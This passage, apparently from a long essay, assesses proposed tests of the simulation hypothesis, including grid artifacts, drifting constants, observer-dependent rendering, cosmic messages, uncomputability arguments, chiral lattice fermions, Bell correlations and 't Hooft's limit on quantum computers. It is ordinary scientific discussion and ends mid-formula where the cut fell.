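A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how finding a cubic pattern would change the probability of the simulation hypothesis. Suppose that before the discovery, someone assigns a probability of 0.98 to an unsimulated world with no grid, 0.01 to a natural grid, and 0.01 to a simulation by any method. In an unsimulated world with no grid, the chance of the pattern might be one in a million. With a natural grid, it might be 0.2, since the grid could be too fine to detect. In a simulation, it might be only 0.02, because simulators could use a finer grid, better equations or no grid.

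| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the pattern | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, no grid | 0.98 | 0.000001 | 0.00000098 | 0.00045 |
| Unsimulated, natural grid | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.909 |
| Simulated by any method | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.091 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three products. The pattern is evidence for the simulation hypothesis, because it makes that hypothesis nine times as probable as before. But a natural grid is now ten times as probable as a simulation, although the two were equally probable at the start.

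If both hypotheses made the pattern equally likely, observing it would not change the ratio of their probabilities. With the numbers above, each would end up with a probability of almost exactly one half. The pattern would then be strong evidence for a grid, but it would not help determine who or what produced the grid.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which people dispute for the reasons that Kipping's calculation illustrates. Someone whom Bostrom had persuaded to give the simulation hypothesis a starting probability of 0.2, taking the increase from the unsimulated world with no grid, would end up at about two thirds. The result also depends on the one-in-a-million chance that an unknown field or some other effect could imitate a grid. If that chance were one in a thousand, the probability of an unsimulated world with no grid would be about 31% after the discovery.

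A feature would favour a simulation over a natural grid only if it were more likely in a simulated world than in a naturally discrete one.

### Drifting constants and sudden corrections

The cosmologist Barrow argues in *Living in a Simulated Universe* that people in a simulation might expect occasional glitches and small drifts in the constants of nature. Animators make light glitter on a lake by using rules of thumb that look right unless someone looks too closely, rather than by solving the equations of quantum electrodynamics. Simulators might do the same with a whole universe, and the small errors would accumulate until someone corrected them. The inhabitants would see the constants drift and then suddenly jump. Barrow (2005) concludes in *The infinite book* that the flaws of nature would matter as much as its laws for understanding reality.

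Physicists have looked for drifts in the constants of nature for reasons unrelated to simulation. Comparisons of atomic clocks limit any present change in the fine-structure constant to a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. A drift of that size since the Big Bang would add up to only a few parts in 100 million. Around 2000, a group led by John Webb reported that light from distant quasars implied a value several parts per million lower in the past, but later measurements have not confirmed this.

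A confirmed drift would not be clear evidence of a simulation. In many theories, the value of a so-called constant depends on a field and changes with it. Barrow himself published a theory of this kind with Håvard Sandvik and João Magueijo in 2002. If the fine-structure constant turned out to be drifting, physicists would fit equations like theirs to the data and explain the drift as a consequence of a new law.

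*The Search for Technosignatures* also lists brief, local violations of conservation laws as a possible sign of a simulation. Early in the twentieth century, physicists thought they might have found a violation of energy conservation in beta decay. Electrons left the nucleus with varying amounts of energy, and some energy seemed to vanish each time. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the exact conservation of energy, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried the missing energy away. It was detected in 1956. Physicists could solve the problem because the anomaly occurred in every sample and always followed the same pattern.

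An anomaly that happens only once is harder to learn from. On 14 February 1982, a superconducting loop in Blas Cabrera's laboratory at Stanford registered a jump of the size that a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole, would have caused by passing through it. Larger detectors never recorded another such jump. Nobody knows what caused the signal, and physicists do not count it as a discovery.

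Even a deliberately provoked glitch might look like an ordinary fault. Coule suggests in *Is there paradox with infinite space?* that if the host computer relied on approximate methods, the simulation's inhabitants might overwhelm it by finding a better algorithm than its own. They would presumably notice this as a wrong answer from one of their own computers, but computers already give occasional wrong answers, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory.

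These cases suggest that a simulation would be hard to recognise by its flaws. Physicists will count a flaw that follows a pattern as a law, and attribute one that doesn't to an error or to physics they don't yet understand. *The Search for Technosignatures* describes a similar problem in the search for extraterrestrial life. People with an "alien-of-the-gaps" attitude see aliens behind every unexplained signal, while those with a "nature-of-the-gaps" attitude always wait for another natural explanation and so could never discover aliens.

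The dilemma has exceptions, because some patterns would fit a simulation much better than anything else. If the constants jumped only when many people were running demanding experiments, physicists could state this as a law, but an overloaded computer would explain it and no known physics would. Calling the pattern a law would not stop it from being evidence of its cause. But a pattern is evidence of a simulation only if a simulation would make it more probable, and it is not obvious that this is true of slow drifts or isolated jumps.

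### Rendering only what someone observes

It would be a more promising sign if events depended on observers. Video games save computing power by drawing only what a player can see. Campbell and colleagues assume that a finite computer would simulate our world in a similar way, so an event would become definite only when information about it became available to a conscious observer. A detector alone would not make the event definite, because the detector is part of the simulation. They propose to test this with variations on the double-slit experiment.

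In the standard experiment, particles pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits and land on a screen. If nothing registers which slit each particle went through, the landing points gradually form light and dark bands, called interference fringes. If a detector at the slits registers the path, the fringes disappear. Campbell and colleagues ask what would happen if the detector worked but nobody could learn its result.

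The simplest proposed test leaves the detectors on but unplugs the cables to the recording device. Another saves the path data and the screen data on separate USB drives, then destroys a random half of the path drives before anyone looks at the screen data. If the computer renders events for observers, interference fringes should appear in the unplugged test and in any screen data whose matching path drive was destroyed.

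Standard quantum mechanics predicts no fringes in either test. Fringes appear only if the two routes leave everything else in the same state, so a detector that responds differently to the two slits removes them, whether or not a cable carries the result any further.

Physicists have already done experiments in which nobody reads the record of a particle's path. In 2004 a group in Vienna passed hot carbon molecules through an interferometer. Hot molecules give off light, which carries away information about their position. Nobody collected this light, but the interference fringes still weakened as the molecules got hotter, as quantum theory predicts. More recently, according to Physics World, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used two single atoms as the slits, with the atoms recording the light's path, and the results also matched quantum theory.

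Campbell and colleagues could reply that the light in the Vienna experiment was available in principle, since somebody could have collected it. But an unplugged detector also contains traces of the path, for example in its circuits. If those traces count as available too, the rendering hypothesis makes the same prediction as quantum mechanics, so the unplugged test can't distinguish them.

Their more elaborate proposals use an experiment called the delayed-choice quantum eraser. A crystal behind the slits produces a pair of entangled photons. The first photon goes to the screen, and the second goes to a set of detectors. Some of these detectors reveal which slit the pair came from, while others mix the two routes and erase that information. When physicists sort the landing points on the screen by which detector the second photon reached, they find fringes in the erased cases.

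Campbell and colleagues suggest using the first photon's landing place to predict what will happen to the second. If x is the landing place and a is the distance between fringes, they calculate that the probability of the path being recorded, not erased, is

P = 1/[1 + 2cos²(πx/a)].

This is 1 in the middle of a dark band and 1/3 in the middle of a bright one. Such a prediction would be remarkable, because the second photon has not yet reached the device that determines what happens to it.

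But the formula covers only one of the two detectors that erase the path. The other detector's fringes fall exactly in the gaps between the first's, so the full pattern for erased photons is cos²(πx/a) + sin²(πx/a), which is 1 everywhere. Quantum mechanics therefore gives a probability of 1/2 wherever the first photon lands.

The same omission undermines a thought experiment in which the experimenter sees where the first photon landed, then uses a switch to choose whether to erase the path of the second. Campbell and colleagues show that the pattern on the screen cannot depend on this later choice. Suppose it did, and the experimenter recorded the path whenever the first photon landed in the half of the screen where fringes would be brighter, and erased it otherwise. Without fringes, 50% of photons land in that half, and with fringes, 18% land outside it. Every photon must land either inside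 or outside that half, so the two percentages should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 68%.

The argument is sound, but Campbell and colleagues assume that fringes will appear on the screen if the experimenter erases all the path information and looks only afterwards. If looking early then removed the fringes, they would take this as a strong indicator of a simulation. But the two erased patterns cancel, so quantum mechanics predicts no fringes on the unsorted screen however long the experimenter waits, and a featureless screen would confirm ordinary physics.

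CUSAC's 2024 press release *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* announced that two teams were working on Campbell's experiments, one led by Farbod Khoshnoud at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, and the other at an unnamed Canadian university. IFLScience reports that Campbell's group raised money for the tests on Kickstarter. Neither team appears to have published results. A commenter in the online discussion *Variations of the Double Slit?* asks why a simulation good enough to fool everyone would leave this one loophole.

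If fringes reappeared whenever nobody could learn the path, the result would overturn standard quantum mechanics, but it would not establish that we are in a simulation. The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed that consciousness makes quantum events definite, and Campbell and colleagues say that their view supports the same idea. Physicists could adopt a new law about consciousness without adding a host world. Still, a law that depended on what people can find out would make more sense in a program that renders events for them than in an unsimulated universe. The dilemma between law and error would therefore only partly apply, because the effect would be more probable in a simulation even if physicists counted it as a law.

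### Known laws as economies of computation

Some writers think the known laws of physics look like those a programmer would choose to save computation. Campbell and colleagues apply this to entangled particles, whose measured properties match over any distance in ways that no local mechanism can explain. A computer can change two stored numbers just as easily whether they represent particles a metre or a light-year apart. Campbell and colleagues also argue that we should expect quantum randomness if the computation is efficient, since the best algorithms for working with incomplete information use random choices.

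Whitworth applies similar reasoning to space and time, treating the Planck length as the size of a pixel, the Planck time as the interval between screen refreshes, and the Big Bang as the moment the system booted up. His method is to list the features of a world like ours, design a program that would produce them, and check whether the design fits what physicists observe.

A simulation design built around known physics will fit known physics, so the fit is weak evidence. Whitworth says that a continuous world could not be simulated. That would make the idea refutable, but no experiment has come near the Planck length. Simulated worlds also do not need the features in question. Many video games, for example, let characters teleport. The Game of Life does have a limit rather like the speed of light, since no influence can travel faster than one cell per step, but this limit follows from the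 rule and would hold equally in a natural cellular automaton. Quantum mechanics is also an odd choice for saving effort, since it is very hard to simulate on ordinary computers.

In *The second law of infodynamics and its implications for the simulated universe hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Melvin Vopson proposes a new law, under which the entropy of systems containing information stays constant or falls over time, whereas thermodynamic entropy tends to rise. He compares this to a computer compressing its data and concludes from this that the universe appears to be a simulation.

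One of Vopson's examples is the virus that causes Covid-19, whose genome lost Shannon entropy as it mutated. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the letters in a message are. For a genome with four letters, it reaches its maximum of 2 bits per letter when all four are equally common. In this virus about 32% of the letters are U and 18% are C, which gives about 1.96 bits. Mutations from C to U are especially frequent, probably because enzymes in human cells edit the virus. These mutations add to the most common letter and remove the rarest, so the entropy falls without any new law of physics. *Living in a Simulation*, by drjo, quotes a further objection from Lorcan Nicholl, that Vopson confuses the entropy of a set of genetic sequences with the thermodynamic entropy of a molecule.

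In *Is gravity evidence of a computational universe?* (2025), Vopson extends the argument to gravity. Matter that has gathered into one object takes less information to describe than the same matter scattered through space, so he interprets gravitational attraction as a form of data compression. But in 2010 the physicist Erik Verlinde derived Newton's law of gravity from information and entropy without assuming that the universe is a simulation. Deriving a known law also gives physicists nothing new to test.

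Even if Vopson's law were correct, a tendency toward economy would be weak evidence of a programmer. Pierre Louis Maupertuis made a similar inference in the 1740s. He found that moving bodies behave as if they minimise a quantity called action, and he presented this as proof of a wise creator. Physicists still use a version of his principle but don't regard it as evidence of a creator.

### Messages

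A message could avoid the dilemma more completely, because it could be too orderly to be an error and too specific to be an undesigned law. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you with a message that you are living in a computer simulation and a prompt to click for more information. Many people would have to see the window, and preferably cameras would record it. Bostrom points out that we should expect some people to report glitches even if we are not simulated, because people hallucinate, misremember and lie.

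In *Message in the Sky*, Hsu and Zee propose that a creator could leave a message in the relic radiation from the Big Bang, which any advanced civilization in the universe can observe. Nobody inside the universe could have written on it, because no signal has had time to travel between its different regions. The radiation's temperature varies by about one part in 100,000 across the sky, and the strength of the variation at each angular scale could stand for one of three symbols, depending on whether it was above, below or equal to the expected value. Three symbols are enough to write the matrices that classify certain symmetries, since their entries are all 2, −1 or 0. Hsu and Zee suggest that the message would identify the symmetry behind the forces of nature.

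A creator could write this message without interfering after the beginning. Small adjustments to the law that governed inflation, a proposed burst of expansion in the early universe, would produce the variations that encode it. The message would then follow from the laws of physics, and only its content would show that somebody had chosen those laws.

The sky has limited room for a message. Each multipole ℓ has only 2ℓ + 1 independent samples, so chance makes its strength uncertain by a fraction √(2/(2ℓ + 1)), which is 63% at ℓ = 2 and about 3% at ℓ = 1,000. Hsu and Zee estimated an upper limit of 100,000 bits. Scott and Zibin, in *The Real Message in the Sky*, reduced this to about 300, mainly because the physics of the early universe smooths out differences between neighbouring multipoles. They also noted that the exact strengths depend on where and when someone observes them, so a long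 message could reach only particular observers, though this might not matter to simulators interested only in us. A physical constant would hold even less. The fine-structure constant, for example, is known precisely enough for only about 33 bits.

In *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum*, Hippke (2020) looked for such a message in data from the WMAP and Planck satellites. He wrote 1 for each multipole that was stronger than the standard model of cosmology predicts and 0 for each that was weaker. Data from the two satellites gave the same result for 83 of the first 100 digits. Hippke compared the sequence with the binary digits of π and other constants, and searched for parts of it in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, but found nothing convincing. The first 500 digits split 254 to 246 and passed standard tests of randomness. Those tests can't exclude a message,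 because the digits of π would pass them too.

A clear message would have been very strong evidence. The chance that 300 random binary digits match the first 300 of π is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Luck would be an implausible explanation for such a match, even allowing for the many other constants and codes a researcher might try.

A message in the universe would be evidence of an author, but not necessarily of a computer. Hsu and Zee imagine that our universe might be a school science project in a larger universe, and a student who started a physical universe could leave the same message as one who programmed a simulation. A pop-up window would be stronger evidence of a program, because someone would have to interfere with the world while it was running.

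Physicists who discover a smallest length cannot tell from measurements whether the simulators meant to reproduce it or introduced it by accident, but the simulators could tell them in a message. The physicists would then have to decide whether to believe the message. They could look in it for something they could check but could not have produced themselves, such as the exact times of the next thousand clicks of a Geiger counter. A correct list would show that the sender had access to whatever determines the clicks, and would make the rest of the message more credible.

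### Simulators who hide the evidence

Bostrom doubts that any of these tests would work, because simulators advanced enough to create conscious people could probably also stop them from noticing anything wrong. They could edit witnesses' memories, change instrument readings and data files, or restart the simulation from before the error. drjo makes the same objection, arguing that we would be part of the game rather than players in it, so its makers could delete our knowledge of a glitch.

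The possibility that simulators hide glitches especially weakens the evidence from not finding any. Suppose that a flawed simulation had a 90% chance of producing an unmistakable glitch by now, and that an unsimulated world would never produce one. If the simulators hide nothing, seeing no glitch divides the odds of a flawed simulation by ten. If they have a 99% chance of hiding the glitch, the inhabitants of a flawed simulation would see none 99.1% of the time, so seeing none lowers the odds by less than 1%.

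A glitch that the simulators missed would still count in favour of a simulation. But simulators who can edit data files could also plant a cubic pattern in the cosmic-ray records of a world simulated without a grid. So anyone who explains the lack of evidence by supposing that simulators edit the records has less reason to trust a positive result, at least as a guide to how the program works.

Restarting the simulation after a glitch would not cast doubt on the rest of our knowledge, as editing memories and files would, because it would make no record false. People in the new run would correctly remember a history without the glitch. Everything people learned in the discarded run, including that there was a glitch, would be lost.

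Simulators might also end a simulation if its inhabitants discovered they were in one. Bostrom cites an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene that simulators who want to study how unsimulated civilizations develop would lose interest after such a discovery, because the inhabitants' history would no longer resemble an unsimulated one. If such simulators always ended the simulation at that point, all past tests by civilizations in the simulations they were still running would have found nothing.

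## Arguments that computers could not produce our physics

If one of our physical laws were impossible to compute, no ordinary computer could produce it. Physicists could then rule out most simulations without looking for traces of a grid or a shortcut, which simulators might be able to hide. Several physicists have argued that our laws do include something computers cannot reproduce.

### What computers cannot compute

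A function is computable if a finite list of instructions gives its value for any input after a finite number of steps. In 1936 Alan Turing made this idea precise with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. With enough memory and time, any general-purpose computer can compute the same functions as a Turing machine. Quantum computers can't compute any other functions, though they compute some much faster.

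Turing also found that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the other program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

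The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a computer could calculate anything we can measure about a physical system. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, points out that nobody has proposed an experiment in which we would know the complete starting state of an isolated system but no computer could predict the result. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many results, but Wolpert can allow for this by giving a Turing machine a second tape of random digits.

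If the thesis is true, our physics could be the output of a program; otherwise, simulating our world would require a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute what Turing machines cannot. Physics that is computable but slow to calculate could still be simulated without one, because a host world might have far more time and memory than ours.

### Gödel's theorem and the theory of everything

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that physics contains truths beyond the reach of any algorithm. Their argument has six steps:

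1. A final theory of physics would consist of a finite set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences from them.
2. The theory would have to be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic.
3. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable.
4. Some of these unprovable truths are facts about the physical world, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
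5. A complete account of nature therefore needs something non-algorithmic that determines which of these statements are true.
6. A simulation only runs an algorithm, so it would leave this part of nature out.

They also appeal to Alfred Tarski's proof that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and to Gregory Chaitin's theorem about complexity. They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

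Redden (2025) replies in a December comment, *Provability vs. Execution*, that running a process does not require proving every truth about it. His example is the Game of Life. Its patterns can act as a general-purpose computer, so no program can determine for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. But a laptop can always work out the next step by counting each cell's live neighbours. To show that a computer could not run our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that nature has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

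Redden's reply also answers the physical examples that Faizal and colleagues cite. One is a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every possible material, whether a gap separates its lowest energy level from the next. The proof concerns infinitely large materials, but laboratories contain only finite samples, whose energy levels a computer can calculate.

Step 4 is doubtful too. A typical unprovable truth is that a certain program never stops. This is a fact about infinitely many steps, and no single event in the world depends on it. To connect such truths with black holes, Faizal and colleagues take Chaitin's theorem to mean that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable, which Chaitin did not prove. If n is a random number with a million digits, "n = n" is very complex when written out in full but trivial to prove. Chaitin's theorem concerns statements about complexity. Any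 consistent system of axioms has some limit such that it cannot prove, for any particular string of digits, that the shortest program for producing the string is longer than that limit.

In support of step 5, Faizal and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. Most logicians reject this argument. Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way to know that a complicated system is consistent. A computer can also prove that *if* the system is consistent, the statement is true. Faizal and colleagues then define their non-algorithmic component as one that no algorithm can reproduce. This definition implies that a simulation would lack the component, but it doesn't show that nature has it.

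### The sign problem

In 2017, popular articles reported that physicists had proved we are not living in a simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in a blog post, *Because you asked*, that the simulation hypothesis "has not been falsified". The articles were about a paper by Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*. Its preprint concerns quantum Monte Carlo, one method of simulating quantum systems, and makes no claim about simulated universes.

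The method, like a lattice QCD program, averages over a random sample of possible histories in imaginary time. Each history has a weight, and histories with larger weights appear more often in the sample. This works well if every weight is positive, because the weights can then be treated as probabilities.

For many systems, however, some of the weights are negative or complex numbers. Physicists can sample histories by the size of their weights and keep track of the signs, but the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If 50.05% of the sampled histories count as +1 and 49.95% as −1, the average is 0.001. The random error in a sample of n histories is about 1/√n, so it takes a million histories just to make the error as small as the average, and a hundred million to measure the average to within 10%. In a typical case of this difficulty, known as the sign problem, doubling the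 size of the system squares the average, to 0.000001, and it then takes a trillion histories to make the error as small as the average.

Physicists can sometimes remove the problem by describing the system with different variables. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that for certain systems no local change of variables, in which each new variable depends on only a few neighbouring old ones, can remove it. Their main example is a version of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which waves travel along the edge of a material in one direction only. If all the weights were positive, a table of real numbers would describe how the system changes from one step of imaginary time to the next. Every wave on an edge would then have a partner on the same edge travelling the opposite way. The system has no such partners, so the weights cannot all be positive.

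Ringel and Kovrizhin explicitly exclude non-local methods from their analysis. They also note that tensor networks, which compress the description of a quantum state without random sampling, have no sign problem, though these too have trouble with the quantum Hall effect. In principle, a computer could store the whole quantum state of any finite number of particles, but this takes an enormous amount of memory. For 300 particles with two states each, it would have to store 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers. A quantum computer could represent the same particles with about 300 quantum bits. The result therefore shows that some simulations require a lot of computation for one kind of program, but it doesn't show that anything is uncomputable.

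### Left- and right-handed particles on a grid

In the abstract of his talk *Are we Living in the Matrix?*, the physicist David Tong (2021) calls the title a "daft question" but finds beneath it the serious question of whether a computer could simulate the known laws of physics. He answers that the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem, which explains fermion doubling, rules this out. Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, considers this argument unusually specific and technical for an objection to the simulation hypothesis.

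The weak nuclear force is hard to simulate because it acts on left-handed particles but not right-handed ones. On a simple grid, each left-handed particle acquires a right-handed double that the force also acts on. Wilson's method removes the doubles but mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. If the two carry different charges, this mixing breaks gauge symmetry, the freedom to redefine the fields separately at each point without changing anything measurable. The theory of the weak force is inconsistent without that symmetry.

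Tong first presented the difficulty in an essay for a contest on whether reality is digital or analogue, and a version of the essay appeared in Scientific American as *Is Quantum Reality Analog after All?* The contest essay was more cautious than the talk. In it, Tong thought the problem was probably just very difficult, and offered it as a warning to people who find it obvious that nature is digital.

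Physicists had already found a way around part of the theorem in the 1990s. Let D be the grid's version of the operator in Dirac's equation, and γ₅ the operation that distinguishes left from right. The theorem assumes that γ₅D + Dγ₅ = 0. Physicists replaced this with

γ₅D + Dγ₅ = bDγ₅D,

where b is the lattice spacing. The right-hand side vanishes as the grid becomes finer, so the usual distinction between left and right returns at long wavelengths, and there are no doubles.

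This solution created a new difficulty, because which fields count as left-handed now depends on the force fields around them. For every arrangement of the force fields, physicists have to choose a phase, a complex number of size 1, and these choices must fit together without breaking gauge symmetry. This is possible only if the particles' charges balance. In a world with one dimension of space, the squared charges of the left-moving particles must have the same sum as those of the right-moving particles. For example, left-moving particles with charges 3 and 4 balance right-moving particles with charges 5 and 0, since 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². The known quarks and leptons satisfy the corresponding conditions for our world. In the late 1990s Martin Lüscher found a consistent choice for forces similar to electromagnetism, but the problem remained unsolved for the full Standard Model.

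*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, October 2026) solved the problem for a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. The construction compares the particles on finer and finer grids and uses the comparison to fix the phases on the original grid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model led the work on the proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified.

A month later, Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, described a simpler variant, which Hsu had found independently. It keeps only the force fields on the grid, fills in smooth values between the grid points, and lets the particles move in the resulting continuous space, so the particles aren't doubled. A computer still has to approximate the continuous equations, but Witten shows that it can do this using the squares of the operators involved, which don't produce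 doubles. In a finite region the grid has a finite number of links, so a computer could in principle evaluate the theory to any desired accuracy. Tong's claim that the Standard Model cannot be simulated at all therefore no longer holds, although the sign problem remains: the weights are not positive, so Monte Carlo methods won't work.

Craig describes his formulation as "one of principle, rather than practice". Like Witten's, it uses imaginary time, so neither formulation provides a program that advances a world from one moment to the next.

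There has been more progress on simpler theories. Lootens and Singh (2026), in *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*, simulated the one-dimensional world with charges 3, 4, 5 and 0. They used tensor networks, which avoid the sign problem, and gave each grid point a finite number of possible states. They obtained 1.002 ± 0.001 for the long-distance value of the central charge, a quantity that roughly counts the kinds of massless wave. The predicted value is 1. Cohen, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer*, kept space continuous, ignored all states above a certain energy, and calculated the energy levels of a closely related model on a laptop. Their results agreed with the exact solution. Lootens and Singh expect that a practical method for the Standard Model will need further ideas.

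### Pseudo-random numbers and Bell's theorem

As far as anyone can tell, the results of quantum measurements are random. An ordinary program cannot generate truly random numbers, so programmers use pseudo-random ones, which look random but follow from a formula and a starting number. If a simulation used pseudo-random numbers to produce the results of quantum measurements, its inhabitants might discover the formula.

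John Bell showed in the 1960s that measurements of entangled particles can be correlated in ways that no deterministic mechanism can produce unless the result of one measurement depends on what happens at the other. In a game that illustrates this, Alice and Bob, who are far apart, each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received 1, and if their answers match in all other cases. Without communicating, they can win at most 75% of the time using any ordinary strategy, but about 85% of the time if they base their answers on measurements of entangled particles.

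A simulation could easily provide such a dependence, because the program can look up both x and y. In each round it could generate a pseudo-random bit r and another bit s, which is 1 in about 15% of rounds, and then set

a = r and b = r + xy + s,

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. This gives the right proportion of wins. Bob learns nothing about x from his answer, because r makes b look like a coin toss. But if Bob worked out the formula, he would know r and s in advance. He could then set y to 1 and calculate x = b + r + s. Alice could send him messages instantly over any distance.

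*Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. It applies to any deterministic, computable process that produces such correlations, provided that Alice and Bob know an upper limit on how long the computation takes. They use some rounds for learning, with values of x and y agreed in advance, and others for sending the message. Bob goes through a list of all programs that run within the time limit and uses the first one that fits the results so far. Whenever a new result doesn't match that program, he moves on to the next one that fits. The correct program is on the list, so he makes only a finite number of mistakes. If the whole procedure takes an hour and Alice is two light-hours away, the message arrives before light could.

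Pseudo-random numbers therefore probably cannot simulate a quantum world perfectly, because the inhabitants could in principle send such messages. Even without entangled particles, anyone who knew the formula could predict when a radioactive atom would decay. A perfect simulation would probably need a source of true randomness in the host world, so that there would be no formula to learn.

In practice the inhabitants would have little chance of finding the program. Suppose they knew the formula and lacked only a 256-bit seed. A few hundred results would contain enough information to identify the seed, but there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. If the formula were good enough that no method was quicker than trying them all, a computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Bob could also never be certain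 that he had found the correct program, since a wrong one can fit the results for a very long time.

The inhabitants would also need a time limit. Bendersky and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume one, because physics restricts how many operations per second a given mass can perform. But that restriction comes from our physical laws, and a host computer would obey the laws of the host world.

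The program might be able to defeat the procedure. The theorem assumes that the results depend only on x, y and the round number. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) describes a related loophole. If Alice or Bob chooses settings by an algorithm, someone who prepares deterministic devices in advance can make them believe they have seen Bell correlations. In a simulation without true randomness, an algorithm determines everything the inhabitants choose. A program that looked up their plans in its memory could behave one way in the learning rounds and another way when Alice tried to send a message.

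Success would be an extraordinary discovery because it would show that an algorithm produces quantum randomness. But the algorithm might belong to a natural cellular automaton rather than to a simulator's program.

### 't Hooft's limit on quantum computers

't Hooft's theory that a cellular automaton underlies quantum mechanics also has to explain Bell's correlations. He does so by denying that the experimenters' choices are independent of the particles they measure. His theory predicts that, if nature is ultimately a classical machine, a quantum computer cannot outperform a classical computer of the same size with one memory cell in every Planck-sized volume, each updated once per Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds).

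This limit is very high. A cubic metre contains about 2 × 10¹⁰⁴ Planck volumes, so the imaginary classical computer would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴⁷ operations per second. 't Hooft allows that the computer may have only one cell for each Planck-sized patch of its surface, which would reduce the figure to about 4 × 10¹¹³.

't Hooft suggested a test using a large quantum computer, which should be able to factor a number with millions of digits into primes. The standard classical method would need roughly 10⁶⁶⁰ operations for a number with one million digits, far more than the imaginary computer could perform. He wrote that if engineers built a quantum computer that could factor such numbers, his theory would be false, unless someone found a much better classical method. By the same estimate, numbers with 10,000 to 20,000 digits would reach the limit for a cubic-metre machine running for one second.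 The numbers used to protect much internet traffic have only 617 digits and would take about 10³⁵ operations, so factoring one would not test the theory.

Existing quantum computers have not come close to 't Hooft's limit. In December 2024 Google announced that its Willow chip, which has 105 quantum bits, finished a calculation in under five minutes that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10²⁵ years. That corresponds to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ ordinary operations. Even the lower version of the limit would allow over 10¹¹⁶ operations in five minutes.

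A simulation on a classical computer with limited resources would also have such a limit, though it could be higher or lower than 't Hooft's. If quantum computers stopped improving at a definite size and engineers could find no ordinary source of error, this would be evidence that something classical underlies quantum mechanics. If they passed 't Hooft's limit, this would be evidence against his automaton but not against a simulation, because the host computer could be a quantum computer or a bigger classical one.

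### Why observation cannot establish uncomputability

These arguments all face the problem that any finite set of data fits some computable law. For example, if physicists record a million measurements, each with a result of 0 or 1, a program that contains the list of results will reproduce all of them. That program would be a terrible theory, but its existence means the data cannot prove that no program produced them.

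Suppose physicists found a crystal that seemed to solve the halting problem. They feed in a program, and the crystal glows if the program will ever stop. When it glows, they can check by running the program until it stops. When it stays dark, they can sometimes prove that the program runs forever, but no method works in every case. Even after a million correct answers, the crystal might contain only a clever program that will fail on the next question, or a list of prepared answers.

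A million correct answers to very hard questions could still be strong evidence of hypercomputation, since it would be strange to find a list of them in a crystal. This is a judgment about which explanation is more plausible, and people have to make the same kind of judgment when they compare simulated and unsimulated worlds. Even if physicists accepted that the crystal was a hypercomputer, simulators in a host world with hypercomputers could have produced it.

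Chaitin's theorem shows that no fixed system of axioms can prove that a particular sequence of results is random if the sequence is long enough. Yet nearly all long sequences are random in the sense that they have no description much shorter than themselves. Physicists can therefore never rule out that a short program generates their data.

No amount of data can establish that nature is computable either, because the next measurement might not fit any program that physicists have tried.

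### When a universe can simulate itself

Wolpert asks what would follow if our universe were computable, without trying to determine whether it is. He treats universes as systems that change over time. Roughly, one universe can simulate another if it can contain a computer that takes a description of the other's state and works out what that state will be at any chosen later time.

The physical Church–Turing thesis implies that a computer could calculate how a universe develops. The reverse thesis, as Wolpert calls it, is that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with as much memory as it needs. Wolpert proves that a universe satisfying the reverse thesis can simulate any universe satisfying the physical Church–Turing thesis. Two universes that satisfy both theses can therefore simulate each other.

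A single universe that satisfies both can also simulate itself. This looks impossible at first, since the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, and that computer would have to contain another simulation, and so on. Wolpert deals with this problem using a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) explains that Kleene's proof in essence constructs a program that reproduces itself. An English sentence can do something similar:

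Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces the whole text again, although the text doesn't contain a complete copy of itself.

In mathematical terms, let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some further input. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that, for every input x,

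e(x) = f(e, x).

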